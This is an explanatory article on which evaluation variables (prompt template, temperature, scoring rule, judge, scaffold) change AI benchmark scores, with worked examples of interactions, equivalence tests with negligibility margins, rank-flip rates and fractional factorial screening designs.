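# Finding which evaluation variables change AI benchmark results, and what is lost by fixing or dropping the rest

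## Evaluation variables and the cost of testing them all

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers, researchers and regulators use benchmarks to compare models and judge what they can do. They usually report the result as a single number, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. That number depends on both the model and how the evaluator ran the test, including the wording around each question, the text generation settings and the software that read the answers. An evaluation variable is anything about how the test is run that could change the result.

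According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, evaluators can push a single model's accuracy close to zero or up to roughly 90% by changing the question format, the request for step-by-step reasoning and the answer length limit. These changes can also reverse the ranking of models.

To learn the effect of every such choice, an evaluator would have to test all of them in every combination, which is feasible only in small experiments. In practice, evaluators vary a few variables, hold others constant and leave the rest out. The hard part is knowing which variables they can safely leave out and how much accuracy they lose by doing so.

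### From question to score

An item is a single question in a benchmark, such as a multiple-choice maths problem with four options. Before a model sees the item, the evaluator puts it into a prompt template, which *State of What Art?* defines as a string with placeholders for the input. The template could be worded in many ways, but three well-known benchmark collections, MMLU, BIG-bench and HELM, used one template per task for every model. The evaluator also decides how many worked examples to place before the question, which ones to use, and what order the four options appear in.

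The model then generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from candidates with different probabilities. When the temperature setting is 0, it always picks the most likely token, and at higher temperatures it picks less likely tokens more often. Setting a seed, the number that starts the random number generator, makes random choices repeatable if the model's provider supports it. The evaluator also limits the answer's length.

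The harness is the software that sends items to the model, reads its answers and computes the score. If its scoring rule accepts only a bare "C", it marks a right answer wrong when the model replies with a sentence ending in "(C)". For essays and other answers with no key to check against, evaluators often use a judge, a language model that grades another model's output. They must then choose which judge to use, what instructions to give it and the order in which it sees the answers.

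An agent is a model inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, memory and a loop of steps so that it can, for instance, edit files until a test passes. Its score may also depend on the scaffold and on the budget of tokens, steps, time or money.

There is no agreed complete list of evaluation variables. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) includes most of the choices above and adds the hardware and how the evaluator accesses the model, but it describes its framework as not exhaustive. *LLM Evaluatology*, a leaderboard from the international benchmarking organisation BenchCouncil, lists ten "indispensable" components.

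### Main effects and interactions

A level is one of the values that a variable can take, such as temperature 0 or temperature 0.7. A configuration is one complete choice of levels, one for each variable. Suppose that an evaluator tests a model with two prompt templates and two limits on answer length, which makes four configurations. The scores here are invented:

| Template | Limit of 256 tokens | Limit of 4,096 tokens |
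|---|---|---|
| Reply with the letter only | 60% | 62% |
| Reason step by step, then answer | 40% | 78% |

The main effect of a variable is the average change in the result when that variable changes, taken over the levels of the others. Raising the limit adds 2 points under the letter-only template and 38 under the step-by-step template, so the main effect of the limit is 20 points. Switching from letter-only to step-by-step lowers the score by 20 points at the short limit, where the model often reaches the limit before it answers, and raises it by 16 at the long limit, so the main effect of the template is −2 points.

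Someone who looked only at main effects would conclude that the template hardly matters. In fact it matters a great deal, in opposite directions. The interaction is the extent to which the effect of one variable depends on the level of another, and here the effect of the template differs by 36 points between the two limits. (Statisticians usually halve this figure, to 18, which puts it on the same scale as the main effects.)

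Interactions also make it unreliable to pick a baseline and change one variable at a time, a common way to save runs. Starting from the 60% cell, the evaluator would see the new template lower the score by 20 points and the longer limit raise it by 2. Adding these effects predicts 42% for both changes together, but the true score is 78%, and a one-at-a-time design never runs that cell. BenchCouncil makes the same criticism of existing studies of language models.

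This happens with real prompts too. *Mind Your Format* (2024) describes an attempt to shrink a pool of templates by removing parts, such as separators, that always did badly. No part did, and the best template could be a combination of "suboptimal" parts. The models tested, including Falcon and Llama 2, are old, so the effect may differ in size on current ones, but the warning against judging parts one at a time still applies.

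A variable can also interact with the tested model, and this is what changes rankings. Suppose a second model scores 65% in all four cells. It beats the first model in three of them and loses by 13 points in the fourth. Which model ranks higher then depends on which cell is tested, a choice many evaluators would make without much thought.

### How the cost multiplies

The number of configurations is the product of the numbers of levels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On Meta-Evaluation*, defined a space of six variables for multiple-choice maths problems:

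| Variable | Levels | Number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | 0 to 7 | 8 |
| Step-by-step instruction | none, or one of three versions | 4 |
| Order of the options | unchanged, or one of three kinds of swap | 4 |
| Language | Chinese, English, German | 3 |
| Changes to the options | none, random | 2 |
| Role assigned to the model | none, mathematician, student, maths teacher | 4 |

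That gives 8 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 3,072 configurations. Running every configuration once on 20 problems takes 61,440 answers from each model. The team did this three times for two models and, to limit expense, only once for a third, which took 430,080 answers in total. They ran every configuration so they could check cheaper methods against a known average.

The twenty problems are a small sample of MATH-500, and the six variables don't include temperature. Running all 500 problems once in every configuration would take about 1.5 million answers per model, and testing four temperatures would raise that to over 6 million. Agent benchmarks cost more per item because each item is a long task. At an assumed price of one dollar per attempt, running 500 tasks once in each of 3,072 configurations would cost about $1.5 million per model.

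Testing every combination is feasible when there are few of them. *PhysAI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of decision-making for drones, varied only two variables. It crossed three prompting strategies with four temperatures, which made 12 configurations per model, and repeated each three times. It then chose one configuration for each model and froze it for three runs on 500 held-out questions.

### The perfect and the pragmatic evaluation

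Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluatology*, wrote the trade-off between cost and accuracy down as an optimisation problem. They intended it for evaluations of every kind, from computer processors to drugs. Their term "evaluation model" has nothing to do with an AI model. It means the whole set-up: the thing under test together with the conditions of the test. The cost of a set-up M is

cost(M) = μ‖M‖ = μ‖K₁‖ × ‖K₂‖ × … × ‖Kₙ‖

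Here K₁ to Kₙ are the n variables, ‖K₁‖ is the number of levels of the first one, and μ is a constant that converts the count into a cost. In the maths example, the first six factors multiply to 3,072, the 20 items are the seventh factor, and the three AI models are the eighth. Treating μ as constant is a simplification, since a prompt with seven worked examples costs more to process than one with none.

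The perfect evaluation model, written M_p, contains every variable and the full range of possibilities, and reproduces real use with complete fidelity. Zhan and colleagues concede that building one may be impossible. The pragmatic evaluation model, M_g, is what an evaluator can afford. It simplifies M_p in two ways: the evaluator removes variables with a negligible effect, and samples from what remains. The problem is then to

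minimise cost(M_g) = μ‖M_g‖, subject to disc(M_g, M_p) < ε

where

disc(M_g, M_p) = disc( v(ρ(c(m(s(M_p))))), v(ρ(M_p)) ) and ε = γ(·)

The long expression is easiest to read from the inside out:

- s is the sampling step, which takes a subset of the perfect set-up.
- m is the modelling step, which simplifies the set-up, and which determines how much accuracy survives.
- c has no explanation of its own. The accompanying text describes a step that makes test conditions equivalent, under the letter e, and c is presumably the same thing.
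- ρ is the measurement, which produces raw results such as a record of right and wrong answers.
- v is the value function, which turns raw results into the figure that the evaluator cares about, such as average accuracy.
- disc is the discrepancy between the two figures, and is zero when the cheap set-up and the perfect one are equivalent.
- ε is the largest discrepancy that the evaluator will tolerate.
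- γ is a risk function, which sets ε according to the stakes. Where a wrong verdict could cost lives, ε has to be small.

The invented table of four scores can stand in for a perfect model. If v is the average over all configurations, the perfect result is 60%. An evaluator who keeps only the letter-only template runs half as many configurations and gets an average of 61%, a discrepancy of one point, which is acceptable if ε is two points. If v is instead the model's best score, the perfect result is 78% and the letter-only result is 62%, a discrepancy of 16 points. Whether a variable is negligible therefore depends on the question the evaluator wants to answer.

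This calculation was possible only because all four scores were already available. The formulation includes no method for estimating the discrepancy when nobody has run the perfect model, which is the only case where the shortcut saves money. Zhan and colleagues recommend confidence intervals, ranges likely to contain the true value, for reasoning from M_g back to M_p. But for this purpose they treat M_g as a sample of M_p and leave out the accuracy lost in simplifying M_p. More items under the letter-only template and the long limit would narrow the interval around 62% but would not move it closer to 78%. The problem is also unresolved for official evaluators. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman, lists identifying and quantifying uncertainty among the open questions for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

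### Four ways to treat a variable

*Evaluatology* advises that negligible variables can be "excluded or controlled for". In practice, excluding a variable and controlling for it have different consequences, and an evaluator has two further options for variables that are not negligible.

Evaluators can study a variable by deliberately testing it at several levels and reporting what changes. *Beyond Benchmarks* does this, estimating main effects and interactions together. The results show how much the variable moves the score over the levels and models tested, provided the design separates its effect from those of other variables. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) reports a check with a second judge on two pairs of models. The gap between Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-Qwen-32B stayed nearly the same, while Olmo-2-13B and Mistral-Nemo swapped ranks. The choice of judge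 clearly can matter, but it is harder to say why it mattered for only one pair, because the second pair also worked under a different prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

Averaging over a variable means running many of its levels and reporting the mean. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-level Randomization*, define a model's true score this way:

S_M = E_{f∼F} E_{(x,y)∼D} I(M(f(x)) = y)

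In this formula, M is the AI model, x is a question and y is its correct answer, both drawn from the data D. The setting f (template, worked examples and so on) is drawn from a population of settings F. I is 1 if the model's output matches y and 0 otherwise, and E is the average. The result describes typical performance across F, so its quality depends on how well F is chosen. With equal weight on the four invented cells, the first model averages 60%, below the second model's 65%. If nine users in ten ask for step-by-step reasoning with the long limit, and the rest divide evenly among the other cells, the first model averages about 76% and beats the second. An average also doesn't show which variable caused the spread.

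Fixing a variable means holding it at one recorded level in every run. In the formula, a single setting replaces the average over F, and Li, Wu and colleagues label that setting "biased". The label is fair if the evaluator presents the result as the model's general score, but the result is still valid as the score at that setting, and anyone can repeat the test. A shared setting can also favour one model in a comparison. The same team found a moderately strong negative correlation between the scores of Llama3-8B and Qwen2-72B across different sets of worked examples, so sets that helped one tended to hurt the other. *PhysAI-Bench* avoids part of this problem by freezing a separate configuration for each model, so its results show how models compare when each uses the configuration selected for it out of 12.

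Evaluators often fix a variable based on the effect they expect it to have, without measuring that effect. *SCORE* (2025), a set of robustness tests, includes one test with ten prompts and another with five random seeds at temperature 0.7. The seed test uses one fixed prompt to save computing, on the grounds that seeds should have little impact on factual questions. That may well be right, but a design that varies prompts in one test and seeds in another cannot detect an interaction between them.

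Dropping a variable means neither varying it nor controlling it. Its effect remains, but the evaluator can make no claim about it. For example, the response times measured in *PhysAI-Bench* include the effects of the provider's infrastructure, request routing and network conditions, so a faster time may reflect a faster model or a less busy server. If a dropped variable changes between runs, repeated runs show some of the resulting variation. If it stays at one unknown level, repeated runs give consistent scores, and a second laboratory that gets a different score has no record to explain why.

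## Deciding how small an effect must be to count as negligible

An evaluator can safely fix or drop a variable if its effect is small enough. How small depends on the result the evaluator plans to report, which may be one model's score, the difference between two models' scores, a ranking, or a pass or fail against a set threshold.

### Which effect matters for which result

The scores below are invented. One evaluator changes the rule for reading answers, and another changes the prompt template.

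| | Strict reader | Lenient reader | Template 1 | Template 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62% | 67% | 71% | 75% |
| Model B | 68% | 73% | 73% | 69% |
| Average | 65% | 70% | 72% | 72% |

The lenient reader adds 5 points to each model's accuracy. That matters when reporting model A's accuracy, but not when comparing the two models, because model B leads by 6 points with either reader. If the pass mark is 70%, model B fails under the strict reader and passes under the lenient one, while model A fails under both.

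The template has a main effect of zero, but changing it raises model A's score by 4 points and lowers model B's by 4, so B's 2-point lead becomes a 6-point deficit.

When the variable moves from one level to the other, model A's score changes by e_A and model B's by e_B. The difference between their scores then changes by e_A − e_B, which is the interaction between the variable and the tested model. The ranking reverses if this change favors the trailing model and is larger than the lead. A pass or fail verdict on model A changes if e_A moves its score across the pass mark. If the mark is 70%, a one-point change can alter the verdict for a model at 69.5%, while a ten-point change would not for a model at 90%.

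A small average effect can hide large effects on individual models. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds. One benchmark measured how often a model resists agreeing with the user's opinions. A "map-reduce" scaffold, which splits a task into sub-questions and then combines the answers, changed the average score on that benchmark by only 0.4 points. But Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8, which cut the gap between them from 38 points to about 2.

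### Why a non-significant effect may still be large

Failing to find a statistically significant difference between two levels of a variable doesn't show that its effect is negligible, though evaluators commonly dismiss variables on this basis. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), a guide for psychologists, notes that the test may have lacked the power (the chance of detecting a real effect) to find a difference. For example, suppose an evaluator collects 500 independent answers under each of two templates, and accuracy falls from 70% to 67%. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −9 to +3 points. It includes zero, so the change isn't significant, but it also includes drops large enough to reorder most leaderboards.

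Drug regulators ran into this problem when manufacturers wanted to show that two versions of a drug reach the same level in the blood. Many manufacturers tested for a difference, found none, and estimated that the test had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference that mattered. Schuirmann (1987) showed in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* that this procedure can favor imprecise studies. In one example, differences of up to 20 units are acceptable. If the observed difference is 10 units and its standard error (the typical size of its random error) is 6, the drugs are judged equivalent. If the standard error is 2, the same difference is statistically significant and the drugs are no longer judged equivalent, although the more precise study gives much stronger evidence that the true difference is below 20.

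### Two one-sided tests

Schuirmann's alternative reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator first sets a negligibility margin m, the largest effect they are willing to ignore. The starting assumption is then that the true effect Δ is at least that large, in one direction or the other:

H₀₁: Δ ≤ −m  and  H₀₂: Δ ≥ m

The evaluator tests each of these separately at the 5% level and concludes that the effect is negligible only after rejecting both. With an observed effect d, a standard error SE and a large sample, that requires

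(d + m) / SE ≥ 1.645  and  (m − d) / SE ≥ 1.645

This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval, d ± 1.645 SE, lies entirely between −m and m. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test has a 5% risk of error and the true effect cannot lie beyond both margins at once. The chance of wrongly declaring a material effect negligible is therefore at most 5%.

Lakens distinguishes four possible outcomes when an evaluator runs both the usual significance test and the equivalence test. With a margin of 2 points, they could look like this (the last row is the template example above):

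| Observed effect | 95% interval | 90% interval | Significant? | Negligible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | −0.9 to +1.5 | −0.7 to +1.3 | No | Yes |
| +1.0 | +0.4 to +1.6 | +0.5 to +1.5 | Yes | Yes |
| +5.0 | +3.8 to +6.2 | +4.0 to +6.0 | Yes | Not shown |
| −3.0 | −8.8 to +2.8 | −7.8 to +1.8 | No | Not shown |

The second outcome, a significant effect that is still inside the margin, is common in large experiments. Gringras registered a margin of 2 points before collecting data. A scaffold called ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, lowered the pooled safety score by 0.8 points. The effect was significant, and its 90% interval of −1.19 to −0.30 was well inside the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, reports significant differences between the languages for four models, but none is larger than 4.8 points and all are inside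 its margin of 10.

An effect can pass as negligible in pooled results but fail for individual models or benchmarks. In Gringras's experiment, a scaffold that adds a critic lowered the pooled score by 0.8 points and also passed. But under that scaffold, GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2 each lost 3.9 points and Llama 4 gained 3.8. On single benchmarks, the ReAct and critic scaffolds passed in only four of eight comparisons. Smaller samples may explain some of the failures, but the critic scaffold raised scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 4.1 points, which is twice the margin. An evaluator who wants to ignore a variable for every model and benchmark has to test it on each of them.

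### Where the margin comes from

Schuirmann leaves the margin to experts in medicine and pharmacology, "not … the statistician!" For benchmarks there is no comparable authority, and recent studies have justified their margins in different ways:

- *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point quality scale. That is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores, and less than the usual variation between human annotators.
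- *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points to compare eight models that it places in one tier, because the gap between that tier and a separate "high-fidelity" tier was 30 to 48 points. It also reports results for 3 and 7.
- *NOLLI* uses 10 points, the tolerance its designers had already allowed when sorting puzzles into difficulty bands.

Basing the margin on the gap between groups is more useful than basing it on the spread of scores, because an effect within the margin is then too small to change a decision, not just hard to notice. But the margin applies only to that decision. Five points is reasonable for telling those two tiers apart, but may be far too wide for ranking the eight models within their own tier. To protect a ranking, the margin on e_A − e_B has to be smaller than one model's lead over the other.

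When researchers have no practical or theoretical basis for choosing a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect their budget lets them test reliably. Readers can then see which effects the data can rule out. But this is a poor standard for deciding whether to fix a variable, because evaluators with smaller budgets can count larger effects as negligible.

Choosing the margin after seeing the data is even worse, because some margin will always be wide enough for the effect to count as negligible. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates such margins but treats them only as "exclusion bounds", meaning that effects at least that large are unlikely. One of its replications found an effect of −0.08 standard deviations with a bound of 0.43, which the paper calls inconclusive.

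Small effects can also add up. A negligibility margin applies to one variable, whereas the tolerance ε in the previous section applied to the whole reduced set-up. If an evaluator fixes five variables and can tolerate a total error of 2 points, each margin has to be 0.4 points to allow for all five effects going in the same direction, assuming the variables don't interact.

Published claims of negligible effects often have no margin. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model (one stored with fewer bits per number) performs as well as the original. None had a numerical margin set in advance, and ten used only words such as "negligible".

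### How many answers a 2-point margin takes

Suppose that a variable truly has no effect, and that the evaluator wants a 90% chance of showing that it is within 2 points. The equivalence test succeeds when the observed effect is no further from zero than 2 − 1.645 SE. A normally distributed estimate centred on zero falls within 1.645 SE of zero 90% of the time. Setting the two limits equal gives

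2 = 3.29 SE, so SE = 0.61 points

The corresponding number of answers depends on how variable they are. At 70% accuracy, the variance of one right-or-wrong answer is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. With n independent answers at each of two levels, the variance of the difference is 0.42/n. Setting its square root to 0.0061 gives n ≈ 11,360, or about 22,700 answers in total. Changes to the plan alter this figure a great deal:

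| Plan (70% accuracy, independent answers, 90% power) | Total answers |
|---|---|
| Margin of 5 points | 3,600 |
| Margin of 2 points | 22,700 |
| Margin of 2 points, true effect of 1 point | 71,900 |
| Margin of 2 points on the change in the gap between two models | 90,900 |
| Margin of 0.4 points | 568,000 |

Comparing models requires the test in the fourth row. It needs four times as much data as the plain 2-point test because it involves four cells instead of two, and the random errors of all four enter the estimate.

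Using the same items at both levels lowers the cost. An item that the model gets right both times, or wrong both times, contributes nothing to the difference between the levels. The noise comes only from items whose result changes, and Singh calls their share "churn". For a churn rate c, a margin m written as a proportion and a true effect of zero, the number of items needed is

n = c × (3.29 / m)²

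With 10% churn and a 2-point margin, the formula gives about 2,700 items. Each is answered twice, so the comparison needs 5,400 answers instead of 22,700. If the answers at the two levels were unrelated, churn would be 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%, and the formula would give the original 11,360 items.

Singh measured churn in 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The median was 12%, about five times the median change in accuracy, because most changes cancelled out. The two models had exactly the same accuracy in 145 comparisons, but got different items right in 128 of those. Churn also varied by benchmark. Its median was 4.8% on GPQA (graduate-level science) and 14% on MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects). At those rates, testing against a 2-point margin requires about 1,310 items on GPQA and 3,790 on MMLU, even though GPQA is the harder test.

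Singh's own figures are lower, at 749 and 2,164. They are meant to give 80% power, but the formula accounts for only one of the two tests failing. When the true effect is zero, either test can fail, so the real power is about 60%. The churn rates are for compression, and a new template or scoring rule may cause more or less churn, so an evaluator should measure it in a small pilot first.

Many benchmarks have too few problems to support a narrow margin, even with pairing. At 10% churn, the smallest margin MATH-500 can support with its 500 problems is about 4.7 points. Equivalence tests therefore require too much data for a first pass over many variables, but evaluators can use screening experiments to shorten the list.

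### Counting reversed rankings and verdicts

When the result is a ranking or a verdict, an evaluator can skip the margin and count how often it changes across configurations. *SafetyRepro*, published in May 2026, does this for three open-weight models: Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Yi-1.5-9B. It varies four things:

| Variable | Levels |
|---|---|
| Prompt template | minimal, with a role, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |
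| Sampling | temperature 0, 0.3 or 0.7 |
| Worked examples | 0, 3 or 5 |
| Scoring | read the answer from the generated text, or take the option to which the model gives the highest probability |

Probability scoring involves no sampling, so it adds only 12 configurations to the 36 that use generated text. Four benchmarks have all 48: TruthfulQA, BBQ (social bias), ToxiGen (recognising toxic text) and XSTest (refusing harmless requests). CrowS-Pairs, a test of stereotypes, can only be scored by probability, so it has 12. Across three models, this makes 612 cells.

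For models A and B, the rank-flip rate is

ρ = min(c_A>B, c_B>A) / N

where c_A>B is the number of configurations in which A scores higher, c_B>A is the number in which B does, and N is the number of configurations. It is 0 if neither order ever reverses and 0.5 if the configurations split evenly. The pass/fail flip rate is

CFR = [2n / (n − 1)] × p(1 − p)

where n is the number of configurations and p is the share in which the model reaches the pass mark. This equals the chance that two different configurations, picked at random, give opposite verdicts. In the results below, the rank-flip rate is for the least stable of the three pairs of models, and the pass/fail rates show the range over the three models.

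| Benchmark | Rank-flip rate | Orderings seen, out of 6 | Pass/fail flips at 50% | Pass/fail flips at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 48% | 5 | 28–51% | 0–22% |
| BBQ | 44% | 4 | 12–44% | 42–50% |
| ToxiGen | 35% | 5 | 0% | 16–25% |
| XSTest | 29% | 6 | 0% | 8–22% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 25% | 3 | n/a | n/a |

The same four variables can be negligible for one result and decisive for another. On XSTest, an evaluator could produce any ranking of the three models by choosing the configuration, yet every model passed a 50% mark in every configuration. On TruthfulQA, Qwen's score ranged from 14% to 69% across configurations, but it always failed a 70% mark.

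The rank-flip rate has no minimum margin, so a lead of one item out of 295 counts as much as a lead of 100. Some reversals may therefore be trivial or due to chance, especially on ToxiGen, where the models' average scores were between 76% and 81%. Chance is unlikely to explain all of them. In a check on TruthfulQA, the order of the models differed between configurations, but changing the item sample within each of four configurations did not change the order, apart from one tie.

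*SafetyRepro* also divides up the variation in scores for configurations that use generated text:

| Benchmark | Tested model | Main effects of template, sampling and examples | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 9% | 35% | 45% |
| ToxiGen | 2% | 27% | 48% |
| TruthfulQA | 25% | 19% | 41% |
| XSTest | 9% | 22% | 54% |

The evaluator's choices affected results more than the choice of model did on three of the four benchmarks, but how much more depends on the method of calculation. For ToxiGen, the ratio of the two effects is 14.9 under one standard method and 4.3 under another. Interactions accounted for the largest share of the variation on every benchmark, and none of the three evaluation variables dominated on any of them, so it is hard to name one that could safely be dropped.

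The fourth variable, scoring, had some of the largest effects. Switching only the scoring method moved Qwen's TruthfulQA result by up to 47 points. Scoring only generated text lowered the rank-flip rate from 48% to 36% on TruthfulQA and from 44% to 25% on BBQ, but raised it from 29% to 36% on XSTest. With probability scoring alone, the ranking on TruthfulQA never changed. The two methods arguably measure different abilities, so part of the overall instability comes from treating two tests as one.

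Removing other levels also had uneven effects. Without the step-by-step template, the flip rate fell to 33% on BBQ and rose to 44% on ToxiGen. Without temperature 0.7, it rose to 50% on BBQ, and XSTest lost one of its six orderings. A flip rate therefore depends on which configurations are included, and these were chosen by hand. The step-by-step template and temperature 0.7 were included as stress tests and have no precedent in the original benchmarks.

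The experiment used one fixed sample of about 295 items per benchmark and small models compressed to 4 bits. Separate checks cover numerical precision and other software packages. In two of the model families, larger models' scores varied less across configurations on some benchmarks but not others. Over four configurations, the gap between the best and worst XSTest scores shrank from 35 points for Qwen2.5-7B to 7 for the 32-billion-parameter version, and from 14 points for the 9-billion-parameter version of Yi-1.5 to 2 for the 34-billion-parameter version. On TruthfulQA, the gap grew from 49 to 63 points for Qwen and from 22 to 28 for Yi.

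## Screening many variables with few runs

An equivalence test of a single variable can take more than 20,000 answers, so an evaluator with a dozen candidate variables needs a way to find the ones that matter with fewer answers. Screening designs test many variables in the same small experiment. Most give each variable only two levels, written − and +. A run is one configuration tested on a set of items, and the designs differ in which runs they include. *Design of Experiments for Screening* (Woods and Lewis, 2015) reviews all the designs in this table.

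| Design | Runs for k variables | k = 5 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variable at a time | k + 1 | 6 | 21 |
| One at a time, from both ends | 2k + 2 | 12 | 42 |
| Full factorial | 2ᵏ | 32 | 1,048,576 |
| Half-fraction | 2ᵏ⁻¹ | 16 | 524,288 |
| Smallest regular fraction | next power of 2 above k | 8 | 32 |
| Plackett–Burman | next multiple of 4 above k | 8 | 24 |
| Definitive screening | about 2k + 1 | 11 | 41 |
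| Supersaturated | k or fewer | 5 or fewer | 20 or fewer |
| Sequential bifurcation, if one variable matters | at most 2 + log₂ k, rounded up | 5 | 7 |
| Elementary effects, four paths | 4(k + 1) | 24 | 84 |

### One variable at a time

Changing each variable alone from a baseline estimates its effect only at the baseline levels of the others, so it misses interactions, as the first section showed. It can also make variables that matter look negligible. In this invented example, the two variables are the judge and the instructions it receives:

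| | Short instructions | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 70% (baseline) | 71% |
| Judge 2 | 70% | 58% (never run) |

The second judge alone doesn't change the score and the detailed instructions alone raise it by one point, so the evaluator would reasonably drop both variables. But using the second judge with the detailed instructions lowers the score by 12 points. Over all four cells, the main effect is −6.5 points for the judge and −5.5 points for the instructions.

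*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) tested five changes to the design and training of a small language model. One change, a gate on the attention layers, reduced the model's prediction error by 0.019 when it was the only change to the baseline. Averaged over 16 combinations of the five changes, the gate had no measurable benefit.

Changing one variable at a time also wastes runs, because each effect is the difference between only two runs. Giving five variables eight runs at each level would take 48 runs this way, compared with 16 in a factorial design.

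A partial repair is to change each variable alone from two starting configurations, one with every variable at − and one with every variable at +. The average of the two resulting changes, both measured from − to +, estimates the variable's main effect, free of two-variable interactions. Half the difference between them estimates the sum of its two-variable interactions, assuming that higher-order ones are small. If a variable interacts with two others in opposite directions, those interactions can cancel in the sum and go unnoticed.

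### A 16-run half-fraction

A full factorial runs every combination of settings and estimates every effect separately. With five two-level variables, its 32 runs yield 5 main effects, 10 two-variable interactions and 16 interactions among three or more variables. If those 16 are close to zero, half of the runs are spent estimating negligible effects. A half-fraction avoids this by running only 16 of the 32 combinations.

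Suppose that a benchmark has open-ended questions, and a judge compares each answer with a reference answer. The evaluator wants to screen five variables:

| Variable | − | + |
|---|---|---|
| P, prompt | answer only | reason step by step |
| E, worked examples | none | five |
| T, temperature | 0 | 0.7 |
| S, scoring | count only "correct" answers | also count "mostly correct" answers |
| J, judge | judge 1 | judge 2 |

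The evaluator writes down all 16 combinations of the first four variables, then fills in the fifth column by multiplying the other four signs:

J = P × E × T × S

In run 2, for example, one plus and three minuses multiply to a minus, so that run uses judge 1. The accuracies are invented.

| Run | P | E | T | S | J | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | − | + | 62% |
| 2 | + | − | − | − | − | 71% |
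| 3 | − | + | − | − | − | 71% |
| 4 | + | + | − | − | + | 76% |
| 5 | − | − | + | − | − | 68% |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | + | 71% |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | + | 63% |
| 8 | + | + | + | − | − | 74% |
| 9 | − | − | − | + | − | 68% |
| 10 | + | − | − | + | + | 76% |
| 11 | − | + | − | + | + | 63% |
| 12 | + | + | − | + | − | 79% |
| 13 | − | − | + | + | + | 60% |
| 14 | + | − | + | + | − | 75% |
| 15 | − | + | + | + | − | 74% |
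| 16 | + | + | + | + | + | 69% |

The effect of the prompt is the average of the eight runs with P at + minus the average of the eight with P at −:

(71 + 76 + 71 + 74 + 76 + 79 + 75 + 69)/8 − (62 + 71 + 68 + 63 + 68 + 63 + 60 + 74)/8 = 73.875 − 66.125 = 7.75 points

The comparison is fair because the design is balanced. Among the eight step-by-step runs, four use each judge, four use each temperature, and so on. The same 16 scores can therefore be used to estimate all five main effects. For an interaction, the evaluator multiplies the two columns of signs and compares the runs where the product is + with those where it is −. This gives the interaction in the halved form that statisticians use.

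With fewer runs, some effects have identical columns of signs, so we can estimate only their sum from the scores. Statisticians call such effects confounded, or aliased.

| Effect | Confounded with | Estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| P | ETSJ | +7.75 |
| E | PTSJ | +2.25 |
| T | PESJ | −1.50 |
| S | PETJ | +1.00 |
| J | PETS | −5.00 |
| PE | TSJ | −1.00 |
| PT | ESJ | −1.75 |
| PS | ETJ | +0.75 |
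| PJ | ETS | +3.25 |
| ET | PSJ | −0.75 |
| ES | PTJ | −0.75 |
| EJ | PTS | −1.75 |
| TS | PEJ | −0.50 |
| TJ | PES | −2.00 |
| SJ | PET | −2.00 |

The −5 estimated for the judge is the judge's main effect plus the interaction among the other four variables. Repeating the 16 runs would reduce the noise but not the confounding, as Sengupta notes about an experiment with the same structure. Separating the confounded effects requires additional configurations, such as the other 16, where J has the opposite sign.

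This half-fraction has resolution V, meaning that no main effect or two-variable interaction is confounded with another. Smaller fractions lack this property. With eight runs, the evaluator could test every combination of P, E and T and set S = P × E and J = P × T. The estimated effect of the judge would then include the interaction between prompt and temperature. This resolution III design gives trustworthy main effects only if the two-variable interactions are small.

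### How large an effect the screen can find

Suppose that each run uses 200 items, accuracy is about 70% and the answers are independent. The standard error of one run's score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.24 points. An effect compares the averages of two sets of eight runs, so its standard error is

3.24 × √(1/8 + 1/8) = 3.24 / 2 = 1.62 points

An estimate is then statistically significant at the 5% level if it is more than about 3.2 points from zero. The prompt and judge effects are well above this threshold. The prompt–judge interaction, at 3.25 points, is barely above it, and with 15 estimates there is a 54% chance that at least one would be significant by luck. Correcting for all 15 estimates raises the threshold to about 4.75 points, which the prompt and judge effects still exceed but their interaction does not.

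The screen can detect large effects, but it does not show that any of the other variables is negligible. The estimate for temperature is −1.5 points, with a 90% interval of about −4.2 to +1.2. Even an estimate of exactly zero would have an interval of ±2.7 points, which is too wide to show that the effect is within a 2-point margin.

To have a 90% chance of confirming that a variable with no true effect falls within the 2-point margin, the evaluator would need about 1,420 items per run, or 22,700 answers in total. This total covers all five variables and is the same as the equivalence test in the previous section needed for one. Changing one variable at a time would take about 68,000 answers for the same precision.

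Using the same 200 items in every run usually makes the estimates more precise than calculated here. To compare two models, the evaluator can run the 16 configurations on both and subtract one model's effects from the other's. If the answers are independent, the standard error of each difference is about 2.3 points.

When experimenters have not repeated any runs and have no formula for the noise, they often use Lenth's method, which estimates the noise from the spread of the effects. It assumes most effects are close to zero. In Sengupta's experiment many were not, and the method's estimate was about six times the noise measured by repeating runs. Benchmark evaluators can usually avoid this problem by calculating the noise from the results on individual items.

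### Plackett–Burman and supersaturated designs

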